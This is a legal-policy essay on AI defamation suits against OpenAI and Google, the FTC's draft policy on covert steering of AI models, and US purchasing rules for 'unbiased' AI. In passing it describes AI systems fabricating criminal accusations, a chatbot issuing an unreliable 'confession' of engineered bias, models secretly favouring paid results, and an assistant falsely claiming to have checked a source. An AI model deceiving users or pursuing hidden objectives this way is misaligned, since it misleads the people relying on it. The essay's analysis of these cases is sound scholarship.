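The decision is a weak guide to harder cases because Walters had so little evidence. Goldman argued in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters should have dropped the suit once he conceded that he had suffered no damage. Goldman also saw a problem with judging care by industry standards, since OpenAI is large enough to set them and smaller companies may struggle to meet them. No higher court appears to have reviewed the decision, and judges elsewhere need not follow it.

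### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, had more evidence that he had complained about the falsehoods and that other people had seen them. He had already sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* mentions reports that Meta agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

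Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" for nearly two years. In December 2023 he had complained publicly that Bard, then Google's chatbot, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee exchanged emails with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. That month, Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Google's legal department received further letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

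The suit concerns 22 outputs from the weeks after those letters. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. She had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations, and Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's success be possible, not probable. Adams (2026) explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that the case could therefore go forward without a ruling on the harder questions about AI.

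Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own output. He says Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe these admissions but nothing else the chatbot said, and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the admissions. Adams replied that she could not draw that inference against the plaintiff at this stage. She reasoned that the system might have been able to review its own programming, learned that Google designed it to defame him, and reported this accurately, in which case Google would have acted deliberately.

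This theory will be much harder to prove than to plead. A language model ordinarily has no access to its maker's usage records or executives' private intentions, unless someone connects it to the records or includes the information in its training. It can generate a fluent confession the same way it generates a fictitious criminal record. Even if the model represents the confession as true, it may be wrong, so an honesty test would not settle whether the confession is accurate. Google's records of its systems' responses to users would be far better evidence of the 2.8 million figure.

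The allegation of bias can also be tested. An expert could ask the model the same questions about several hundred activists on the left and right and count the invented accusations against each group. A large difference would be evidence of bias in the model, but it wouldn't show that anyone at Google had intended it. To show intent, Starbuck would need evidence such as instructions to engineers, or test results that managers saw and ignored.

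On the more conventional arguments, Adams accepted that Starbuck had adequately alleged publication, since two people had approached him about falsehoods they had received from Google's AI. Starbuck had also described fears for his family's safety, which was enough to allege harm even under Tennessee law, as Google said should apply. The two sides can now gather evidence, and there appears to have been no later ruling on the merits as of early December 2026.

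### Wolf River Electric v. Google

A third case has the strongest evidence of financial loss. In late 2024, customers began cancelling contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Isanti, Minnesota. Some said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it. Executives found the claim in the AI-generated summary above the search results, and Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that they failed to get it corrected with Google's tools.

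Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. It claims between $110 million and $210 million, according to Quinn Emanuel, including several hundred thousand dollars in documented cancellations. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in January because Google had missed the deadline (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). Wolf River had already sent a letter claiming more than $24 million, which put Google on notice that the case qualified for federal court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). No court appears to have decided whether Google defamed the company.

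Wolf River's claim avoids most of the problems that defeated Walters's. Its customers had no special knowledge of the supposed lawsuit, and the summary displayed sources beside the false statement. Wolf River alleges that those sources did not support the statement. If so, its lawyers can argue that Google should have taken a specific precaution, such as checking each accusation against the cited page before displaying it, rather than that Google should never have released the product. They would still need evidence that a reasonable company would have taken that precaution. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, Wolf River could recover its proven losses by showing that Google was negligent.

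### Finding a state of mind when nobody wrote the sentence

A newspaper reporter who invents a source knows it is fake, but when a model generates a fake source, a plaintiff has to look for evidence of fault in what the company's staff decided before the output appeared and what they learned afterwards.

Design choices are the strongest evidence of actual malice when someone chose the falsehood itself. Suppose the boiler company instructs its heating adviser to say that a named rival has been prosecuted for fraud, knowing that this is untrue. The instruction proves actual malice as clearly as a signed article would. A decision to train a model to sound confident is much weaker evidence, because it does not concern any particular person or accusation. Adams noted that courts have treated fabrication as circumstantial evidence of actual malice. That inference depends on a human fabricator,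 however, and models fabricate without anyone wanting them to.

If a developer finds in testing that 2% of its model's statements about people are false, it knows that the model will defame somebody. But it also has reason to think that any given statement is probably true, which is why Cason would not infer actual malice from general knowledge of errors. A more specific test result could support that inference. Suppose the developer found that when users asked its model to summarise a document it could not open, the model invented the contents 80% of the time. The developer would then know that such summaries were probably false, and leaving the fault in place would look reckless.

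The most practical way to prove fault is probably to show that the company was told of an error and failed to act. Courts measure fault at the time of publication, as Quinn Emanuel points out, so a complaint that arrives after a newspaper has gone to press cannot show that the editor knew of the error earlier. But a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, so a company may receive a documented correction days before its chatbot repeats the accusation.

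The notice still has to concern the same falsehood that the AI later produces. Four of Starbuck's 22 outputs repeated the claim about the Capitol attack, so a letter that disproved it could be powerful evidence about those four. Google could hardly have learned from the same letter that its AI would later invent a shooting. Adams did not know what Starbuck's letters contained, because neither side had given them to her.

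It also matters who read the notice. Under *Sullivan*, a plaintiff cannot prove a company's state of mind by combining a lawyer's knowledge that an accusation is false with an engineer's power to stop it. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its legal department and not to the people responsible for its AI's outputs. Adams would not assume that these were different people, since managing an AI product is a team effort, but Starbuck will eventually have to identify those responsible and prove what they knew.

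A duty to act on complaints could make it harder for users to get true information. A company may not be able to reliably correct one fact inside a model, so it might find it easiest to block all answers about the complainant. A politician could then use threats of litigation to remove true accounts of a scandal. The widely followed 1997 decision on Section 230 rejected liability based on notice partly because it would give websites an incentive to remove whatever anyone complained about. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit.

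### How far disclaimers protect a company

OpenAI's warnings helped it in *Walters* because they affected how a reasonable reader would understand the output and counted as evidence that the company had taken care. AEI welcomed this because it encourages companies to be open about errors and journalists to check what chatbots tell them. But a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of embezzlement may not have seen the warning or agreed to any terms, and is harmed if a reader ignores it. Goldman observed that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, all lawsuits of this kind will fail.

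The facts of *Walters* suggest a narrower rule. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about the very document he wanted summarised, which gave him a specific reason to doubt that summary. A permanent small-print disclaimer that AI can make mistakes applies equally to true and false answers, so readers cannot use it to work out which ones to doubt. A newspaper would be unlikely to escape a libel suit by printing on its front page that some of its articles might be wrong.

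Google argued that its disclaimers made it unreasonable to rely on the outputs and negated any inference of malice. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers yet because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. She added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood. Delaware law also does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement, so Google could not win simply by showing that particular readers were sceptical.

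General warnings may become less useful as models improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects users to check outputs less often as they come to trust them, regardless of disclaimers. A company's advertising could also make its warnings less useful, because it is difficult to persuade a court that no reasonable person would believe a product the company sells as an accurate research assistant.

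A company's terms of service can also require private arbitration instead of a trial. Microsoft's Bing combined the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, into an account of one man. Most of the facts were true of one man or the other, but the combined account was false and damaging. A federal court sent the educator's suit to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling on who was responsible.

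### What a legislature could borrow

Neither Cason nor Adams had to decide whose speech a chatbot's answer is. Cason applied the rules for publishers to OpenAI without deciding whether OpenAI wrote the output, and Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Both judges nevertheless applied the actual malice rule, which exists to protect free speech. A legislature could likewise write a fault requirement into an honesty statute, so that the law would not depend on courts deciding that AI output is unprotected.

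A statute could let a person send a company documents disproving a specific accusation, and require the company to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from repeating it. The statute could avoid the difficulty in Starbuck's case by requiring the company to name an employee with authority to act on these notices. If the model later repeated the accusation, a private person could recover for the resulting losses by showing that the company had been negligent. A public figure would have to show that the responsible employees knew the accusation was false, or seriously doubted that it was true, and let the model keep repeating it.

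Such a law would cover some outputs that a strict honesty requirement would miss. If Google's model internally represented the lawsuit against Wolf River as real, the summary was honest, yet customers cancelled their contracts. But the law would not cover the false claim that heat pumps stop working below freezing, because it does not accuse any identifiable person or company.

Legislators could not fill that gap by treating the government as the injured party. In *Sullivan* the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama treat criticism of the police as libel of the commissioner who supervised them. A state that penalised chatbots for damaging the reputation of its subsidy programme or election office would face the same objection, even if the statements were false.

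## The Federal Trade Commission's proposal to treat hidden steering as deception

Consumer protection law covers the false claim about heat pumps that defamation law does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) routinely acts against companies that lie to sell boilers, using Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the federal ban on deceptive business practices. In July 2026 the FTC proposed using Section 5 against a much wider range of conduct that it calls steering, in which a company designs a model to pursue aims other than those its users expect.

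### What the FTC proposed

Executive Order 14365, which President Donald Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the FTC to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to publish a draft for comment. In an FTC press release (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson invited accounts of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

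Public comments on the FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind anyone by itself. The FTC would be telling companies how it reads Section 5, but it would still have to bring cases and defend that reading in court.

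The FTC argues that AI companies have promised customers, directly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and budgets, so consumers reasonably expect truthful and accurate output. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the FTC concludes that a company is likely to deceive users if it steers a model towards objectives they neither set nor expect, unless it adds adequate disclaimers. The draft's main example is a developer that secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

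The FTC would not treat hallucinations, meaning false outputs caused by the technology's limits, as deceptive in themselves. It also sees no problem when a company blocks illegal content or prevents cyberattacks, as the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) explains. But a company could violate Section 5 by understating how often its model makes mistakes.

The FTC's proposal is an unusual non-deception requirement because it compares a model's aims with its maker's promises. A truthfulness requirement would penalise the heating adviser's accidental error about the town's subsidy, but the proposal would not. Unlike a strict honesty requirement, the proposal would cover a boiler company that trained a model on its own misleading brochures.

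### The deception test

The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983. It has to show three things:

1. A company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The agency does not have to find a customer who believed the claim, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comment on the draft. The company's motive does not matter either. The boiler company's chatbot meets all three parts of the test for deception, since it makes a false claim that a reasonable homeowner could believe and that affects which appliance he buys. The FTC could act against the company without a new policy on AI.

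The First Amendment would do little to protect the company, because misleading commercial speech fails the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. The FTC even requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, which a state could hardly require of someone writing an essay about the causes of a war.

This explains why the FTC describes steering as an advertising problem. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the agency would answer free speech objections by saying it targets misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgement. Whether that answer works depends on what the misleading statement is.

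### Claims about a product and claims by a product

The FTC has already brought several cases over AI advertising. One was against DoNotPay, which claimed its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. Another was against Workado, which misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, according to the comment by three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026). The FTC finalised its orders against both companies in 2025.

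In a case like Workado's, the deception is advertising a level of accuracy that the company cannot support. The tool's mistakes, such as wrongly labeling a student's essay as machine-written, are evidence of that violation but not violations themselves, because they do not deceive anyone about what the company is selling. The company can stop the deception by correcting the advertisement, without changing the tool.

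Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's power under Section 5 covers what a company claims about its product, but not the content of a product that is itself expressive. They say the proposal turns a rule against false advertising into a rule about design, because a company that has described its model would have to either build it to fit the FTC's interpretation of that description or publish a disclaimer.

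The distinction between product claims and product outputs is useful, but some outputs are also product claims. The heating adviser's claim about heat pumps is both an output and a sales pitch. An assistant that falsely tells a subscriber it has checked the town's website is making a false claim about the service he is paying for. The company would struggle to describe either statement as editorial judgement.

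In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, an AI writing service, because one feature could generate fake customer reviews. It set the resulting order aside in December 2025. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the draft cites the reversal as a sign that the agency is careful not to burden innovation.

| Conduct | Under the FTC's draft | Likely First Amendment position |
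|---|---|---|
| A company advertises without evidence that its chatbot can replace a lawyer | Deceptive, as under existing law | Little or no protection |
| A seller instructs its chatbot to lie about a rival product | Deceptive, as under existing law | Little or no protection |
| A shopping assistant that promises the cheapest offers secretly favours those that pay commission | Deceptive | Little or no protection |
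| A general-purpose assistant gets a subsidy figure wrong by accident | Not deceptive in itself | No case to defend |
| A developer trains an assistant to stress equity in answers about history, after advertising it as a "thinking partner" | Probably deceptive without a disclaimer | Strong objections |

### Whether marketing can turn every answer into a promise

For the case in the last row of the table, the FTC would have to interpret very general marketing as a promise. The draft cites phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". It also cites xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

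In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) regards much of this language as puffery, meaning boasts too vague or exaggerated for ordinary customers to take seriously. A café can call its coffee the best in town without proving it. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports part of the proposal. He agrees that a company can deceive people by hiding what its model is designed to do, but he thinks the draft assumes facts that the FTC would ordinarily have to prove.

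One of those facts is what the advertisements mean to consumers. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the FTC rely on its own reading of advertisements for Kraft cheese slices, but Sayyed points out that the agency can do this only when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey. Researchers could show an AI advertisement to 500 people and an unrelated one to another 500, then ask both groups whether the assistant has any aim besides accuracy. If 60% of the first group say no, against 25% of the second, the advertisement probably implied that accuracy is the assistant's only aim. If both figures are about 60%, people got the idea from somewhere else.

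The draft contains no survey like this. It relies on a *Forbes* column that cited research by Anthropic and reported that over 90% of users don't fact-check AI outputs. Sayyed observes that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the model's training. Drivers follow a satnav without any view on whether it favours motorways. The FTC also acknowledges that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this.

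Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic stresses safety, so customers can choose between openly different products. These differences make it hard to find one promise that the whole industry has made.

The FTC's best reply is to stop relying on the industry-wide promise and prove its case company by company. "Accurate" is more specific than "thinking partner", and a customer who reads it could reasonably assume that the developer has not trained the model to misstate facts. Sayyed accepts that consumers may well care whether a system answers their question or advances a hidden agenda, but he would still require proof that they do, particularly if the steering affects only a few contested topics. For example, someone who pays for an assistant to fix spreadsheets may not mind how it discusses the French Revolution.

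However, the FTC derives consumers' expectations from more than advertising. In a passage quoted by the civil liberties group ACLU (2026), it also cites the "inherent value proposition of AI systems as tools to solve human problems". This changes the constitutional question, because if the mere act of selling an assistant implies a promise, a company can't avoid liability by withdrawing a slogan. It would have to change the model's output or add a disclaimer, so the FTC would in practice be regulating the output.

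Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF illustrate the danger by imagining a similar policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised, explicitly and implicitly, to report the truth, and that readers rely on this. A newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideological objective ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent and persistent disclaimer. The groups think nobody would regard such a policy as simple consumer protection.

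A defender of the FTC could reply that readers know newspapers have political leanings and can compare them, whereas a chatbot answers in private and seems to be working only for the user. This is a fair point about how easily steering could mislead people, but it does not explain why a general promise of truth would be an enforceable guarantee of every chatbot answer and not of every newspaper article. The comparison with newspapers would be much weaker only if courts decided that AI output is not speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Garcia's case.

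The comparison also works better for ideology than for money. If a boiler manufacturer paid a newspaper to print praise of boilers as news, the FTC could object to the hidden payment without judging the paper's opinions. Its rules on paid endorsements already work this way. The FTC would likewise have its strongest case against a developer that hid commercial objectives, although its draft concentrates on ideological ones.

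### A model has no neutral setting

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no unaltered model for a developer to return to, although the word "steer" implies that a model has a default course. The first stage of training produces a system that imitates patterns in text and may not stop at the right point. Developers then have to teach it to answer questions, take turns in a conversation and adopt a tone, and each step involves choices about what a good answer is.

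A model also isn't necessarily more accurate before those choices. If most of the web pages in its training data repeat a myth about heat pumps, the model will tend to repeat it too, and the developer has to steer it away from that data to make it accurate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, makes a similar objection.

The FTC can prove some kinds of deception without a neutral model by comparing a model's behavior with its maker's promise. Suppose a company advertises that its shopping assistant ranks products by price, but secretly instructs it to list those with the highest commissions first. Investigators could run the assistant with and without the instruction and compare the rankings. The model's thousands of other design choices wouldn't matter, because both versions would share them.

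This reply works because the promise is specific. If the promise is only to give the "best output possible", somebody has to decide which objectives improve an answer and which distort it. The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". A developer that can't tell where the line is may avoid lawful outputs to be safe.

### Accuracy on contested questions

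Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that accuracy becomes an incoherent concept when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole, just as nobody can say whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. Accuracy is easy to define for some other AI systems, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, because doctors can check its results. A chatbot's individual claims, such as the height of a bridge, can also be right or wrong.

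The FTC cites consumers' use of AI for advice on relationships, personal development and spirituality as evidence of how much they trust it, but these subjects make the problem worse. A question about a failing marriage may have many defensible answers, and no official could identify the best one. Sayyed adds that the FTC's 1983 policy on deception generally excludes subjective claims and correctly stated opinions, because they are neither true nor false.

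He would keep the theory but limit it to things investigators can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. This would cover the assistant that falsely claims to have checked the town's website, but it would not let the FTC decide whether an answer about reparations for slavery gives too much weight to historical injustice.

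The FTC could reply that people can be deceived about advice even when it is not false. A financial adviser who recommends a fund because its manager pays her may sincerely believe the fund is good, but her client would still want to know about the payment. On this view, the FTC would only have to prove that the company hid a material objective, and would not need to know the correct answer. This is probably the best version of the steering theory, though it works much better for payments than for ideology. A payment leaves records, but whether a developer is pursuing "equity" or simply thinks its model's answers are fair is often a matter of political opinion.

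Future administrations would also inherit the agency's power to choose the correct answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that another commission could use the same theory against a model's answers about climate science or vaccine safety. They also doubt the present government's reliability. They point out that its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calls the claim that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", although a World Health Organization committee reviewed the research and found that vaccines do not cause autism.

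### Examples from one political side

The draft's examples of steering include equity, historical injustices, "left-wing ideology" and efforts to avoid disparate impact (when decisions disadvantage one group more than another, even unintentionally). Sayyed supports a rule against hidden objectives only if it applies to all of them. He points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also turns a user away from her goal, yet the FTC exempts such refusals without applying its own deception test.

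A better justification for the exemption than the one the FTC gives is that users can usually see when a chatbot refuses to write malicious code and can look elsewhere, but have no reason to suspect a subtly altered answer. This would justify exempting visible refusals made for any reason, including political ones, but not a model that secretly gives weaker answers on security topics.

Evidence about the government's purpose strengthens the charge of viewpoint discrimination. In his press release, Ferguson asked about ideological subversion, and the draft builds on an earlier executive order against "woke" AI in federal purchasing. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contrast the draft with the official response to xAI's Grok, which repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers and at another time praised Elon Musk extravagantly. Those incidents look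 much like the conduct the FTC describes, but the groups found no FTC action against xAI.

The draft also has little factual basis. Its central suggestion is that companies secretly train models to distort facts, which Sayyed traces to one Fox News report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC has not identified a false advertisement or a deceived consumer.

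In the FTC's defence, the proposed rule itself does not mention any political view. It covers any objective that users would not expect, and the draft lists profit and a desire to shape public opinion among the possible motives. Agencies often explain a general rule using the cases that worry them most. A court reviewing an enforcement action against a company that hid commissions might give those examples little weight.

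A developer accused of hiding left-wing objectives would have a much stronger case. Judge Mendez found viewpoint discrimination in California's deepfake law, but the FTC's wording is more even-handed, so the developer would have to rely on the examples, the exemptions and the agency's enforcement record. It could also cite *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court rejected government efforts to correct the balance of private speech. The most effective fix would be Sayyed's, under which the FTC would act, whatever the hidden objective, only when it had evidence that consumers expected something specific and that not getting it mattered to them.

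Civil rights groups also object to the political focus. The ACLU argues that discrimination in hiring, lending or housing is conduct, so a law against it does not force AI to produce false speech. Consumers may also expect an AI tool to obey the law. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) made the same request and accused the agency of serving a political agenda.

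### The disclaimers

A company could keep a model with unusual objectives if it told users about them. The FTC would not accept a notice buried in the terms of service, or one that appears once and is then contradicted by marketing. The further a model departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice would have to be. Sayyed considers this a fair application of existing law, under which fine print cannot correct a misleading headline.

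The difficulty is the notice's content, because the lenient *Zauderer* test covers only purely factual, uncontroversial statements. "This assistant ranks products by commission" would probably qualify, but "This assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would not, because many developers would deny it. For example, a company that trains its model to mention the effects of past discrimination may think this makes its answers about history more accurate.

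Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare such a notice to the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette*, because the company would have to profess a belief about its own values. The comparison is a little strained, since the draft prescribes no wording. A company could describe its objectives in its own words, or stop making the claims that supposedly misled people. Sayyed sees no constitutional problem with a voluntary description, and suggests the FTC expressly promise not to demand more than accurate facts.

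Without that promise, a developer would have to guess how much disclosure is enough. Suppose it displays "We train this model to be accurate, safe and fair" above every conversation. The FTC might object that users still don't know what "fair" means, or that the notice doesn't disclose that fairness sometimes overrides accuracy. The ACLU warns that such an open-ended standard would give the agency too much discretion over editorial decisions. If the FTC would accept only an explicit admission that fairness sometimes overrides accuracy, the company could no longer choose its own words.

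Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF propose that legislators consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The text already exists, so companies would not have to write a statement about contested values. Publishing it would expose the boiler company's instruction about heat pumps. But it would reveal little about objectives that a developer trains into the model, because those do not appear in the prompt. The groups also mention disclosing summaries of training sources and the results of standard tests, but caution that current tests may not be reliable enough to require by law.

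### The claim to override state law

The FTC also argues that Section 5 displaces any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main target is Colorado's law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC fears that a developer might alter accurate output to avoid liability for discrimination without telling its users.

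Sayyed points out that even if a developer did that, it could obey both laws by telling its users. A state law that permits disclosure therefore does not require deception. He adds that courts decide whether federal law displaces state law and give little weight to an agency's opinion in a non-binding document. No court appears to have tested the FTC's argument as of early December 2026.

### Investigations and the October subpoenas

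A policy without legal force can still change what companies do. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had pressed distributors to stop selling books it found objectionable, even though its notices were not legally binding. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite that case to argue that the FTC's draft is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. The argument is somewhat weak, since Rhode Island's commission listed particular books and the FTC has not told any company to withdraw a particular output. The groups' practical concern is more convincing, because investigations are expensive and a developer may change its model to avoid one without ever getting a ruling on whether the FTC was right.

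The FTC has since begun a large investigation of AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios first reported the subpoenas in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An Axios source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October.

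These reports do not connect the investigation to the steering proposal. The request for marketing materials would fit a conventional deception case, in which the FTC compares a company's safety promises with its own records. If a company advertised a safeguard it knew did not work, the case would resemble DoNotPay's, and the First Amendment would be little obstacle. The agency would face much more serious objections if it used the same documents to argue that a model's answers were too left-wing.

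Neither company appears to have publicly raised a free speech defence against the subpoenas by early December 2026. Anthropic could argue that the government is punishing it for its views, citing Trump's February description of it as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". But the FTC is also investigating OpenAI and other companies, which would make it harder to prove that Anthropic's politics were the reason for the investigation.

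## Government-approved truth: the federal purchasing order and xAI's suit against Colorado

The FTC's draft policy would apply to companies that sell AI to the public. It builds on Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and which covers only models that federal agencies buy. The government has much more freedom to set standards for truth when it is the buyer. Nine months after the order, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado over an anti-discrimination law, saying the law would force Grok to put the state's ideology ahead of the truth.

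### What the purchasing order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

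The order's truth-seeking requirement is a truthfulness requirement, because a model can break it through an innocent mistake. Its ideological neutrality requirement is closer to a non-deception requirement, because a vendor may sell a slanted model if it discloses the slant. Vendors can disclose the slant by handing over documents such as the system prompt or test results.

The White House budget office issued the detailed instructions on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to collect paperwork from vendors, but it does not set a maximum error rate or a method for deciding whether a disputed answer is true. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.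 An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and tests for political bias. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's regulations, which would include a state's.

Agencies must include these requirements in new contracts and, where practicable, should add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Vought also tells agencies to describe the requirements as material to payment, so a vendor that knowingly lied about meeting them could be sued under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and it is not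 binding for national security systems.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This is a weakness if the aim is accurate models, since a vendor can choose tests its model does well on. But self-evaluation also makes the order easier to defend, because officials seldom have to rule on whether a particular answer is true.

### Where a customer's freedom ends

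If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys an assistant to answer questions about pensions, it can require the assistant to give correct figures and avoid politics, as it could with a human employee. The assistant's answers are the department's message to veterans, and the First Amendment does not stop a government from choosing its own message. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it let the government fund family planning projects on condition that they not counsel patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government could pay for one activity without paying for the alternative.

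The limit comes from a 2013 case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. Congress had offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV abroad, with two conditions. Recipients could not spend the money promoting prostitution, and most had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups that sued challenged only the second condition, partly because they feared that adopting such a policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes.

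The Court struck that condition down by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. He reasoned that a group could not adopt a belief for its grant and then contradict it on its own time. Roberts thought the government's offer to let groups work through separate affiliates did not help, because the group itself still had to profess the belief.

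Executive Order 14319 is easier to defend because it does not require a vendor to profess anything. A company can sell agencies a model that meets the principles and sell the public a different one. This is practical for at least some developers. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Colorado lists a separate product called Grok for Government. A smaller company with only one model might have to change it for all its customers, but the reason would be cost, not a legal restriction on what it sells elsewhere.

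The order would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if agencies read it broadly. It covers models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and an official could take this to mean that the vendor must train every version that way.

| What an agency does | Likely First Amendment position |
|---|---|
| Rejects a pensions assistant that gets the figures wrong | Allowed |
| Requires the government's version to avoid political opinions | Allowed |
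| Rejects a suitable government version because the vendor's public chatbot defends diversity programmes | Probably unconstitutional |
| Cancels a contract because the vendor's chief executive criticised the president | Probably unconstitutional, unless the agency can show another reason |

The last row follows from a 1996 case about Keen Umbehr, who collected rubbish under a contract with a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech, but courts must also weigh the government's interests as a customer.

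Trump's remarks would help a vendor argue that the order's real aim goes beyond purchasing. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he encouraged all American companies to join the government in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". But encouragement is not a contract condition, so the vendor would still need evidence that an agency had penalised it for the output of its other products.

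As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to have challenged the order in court. Vendors have little reason to sue an important customer while they can comply by supplying documents, many of which they already publish.

### What Colorado required

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 regulated private business, so the state could not defend it as a customer's choice about what to buy. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

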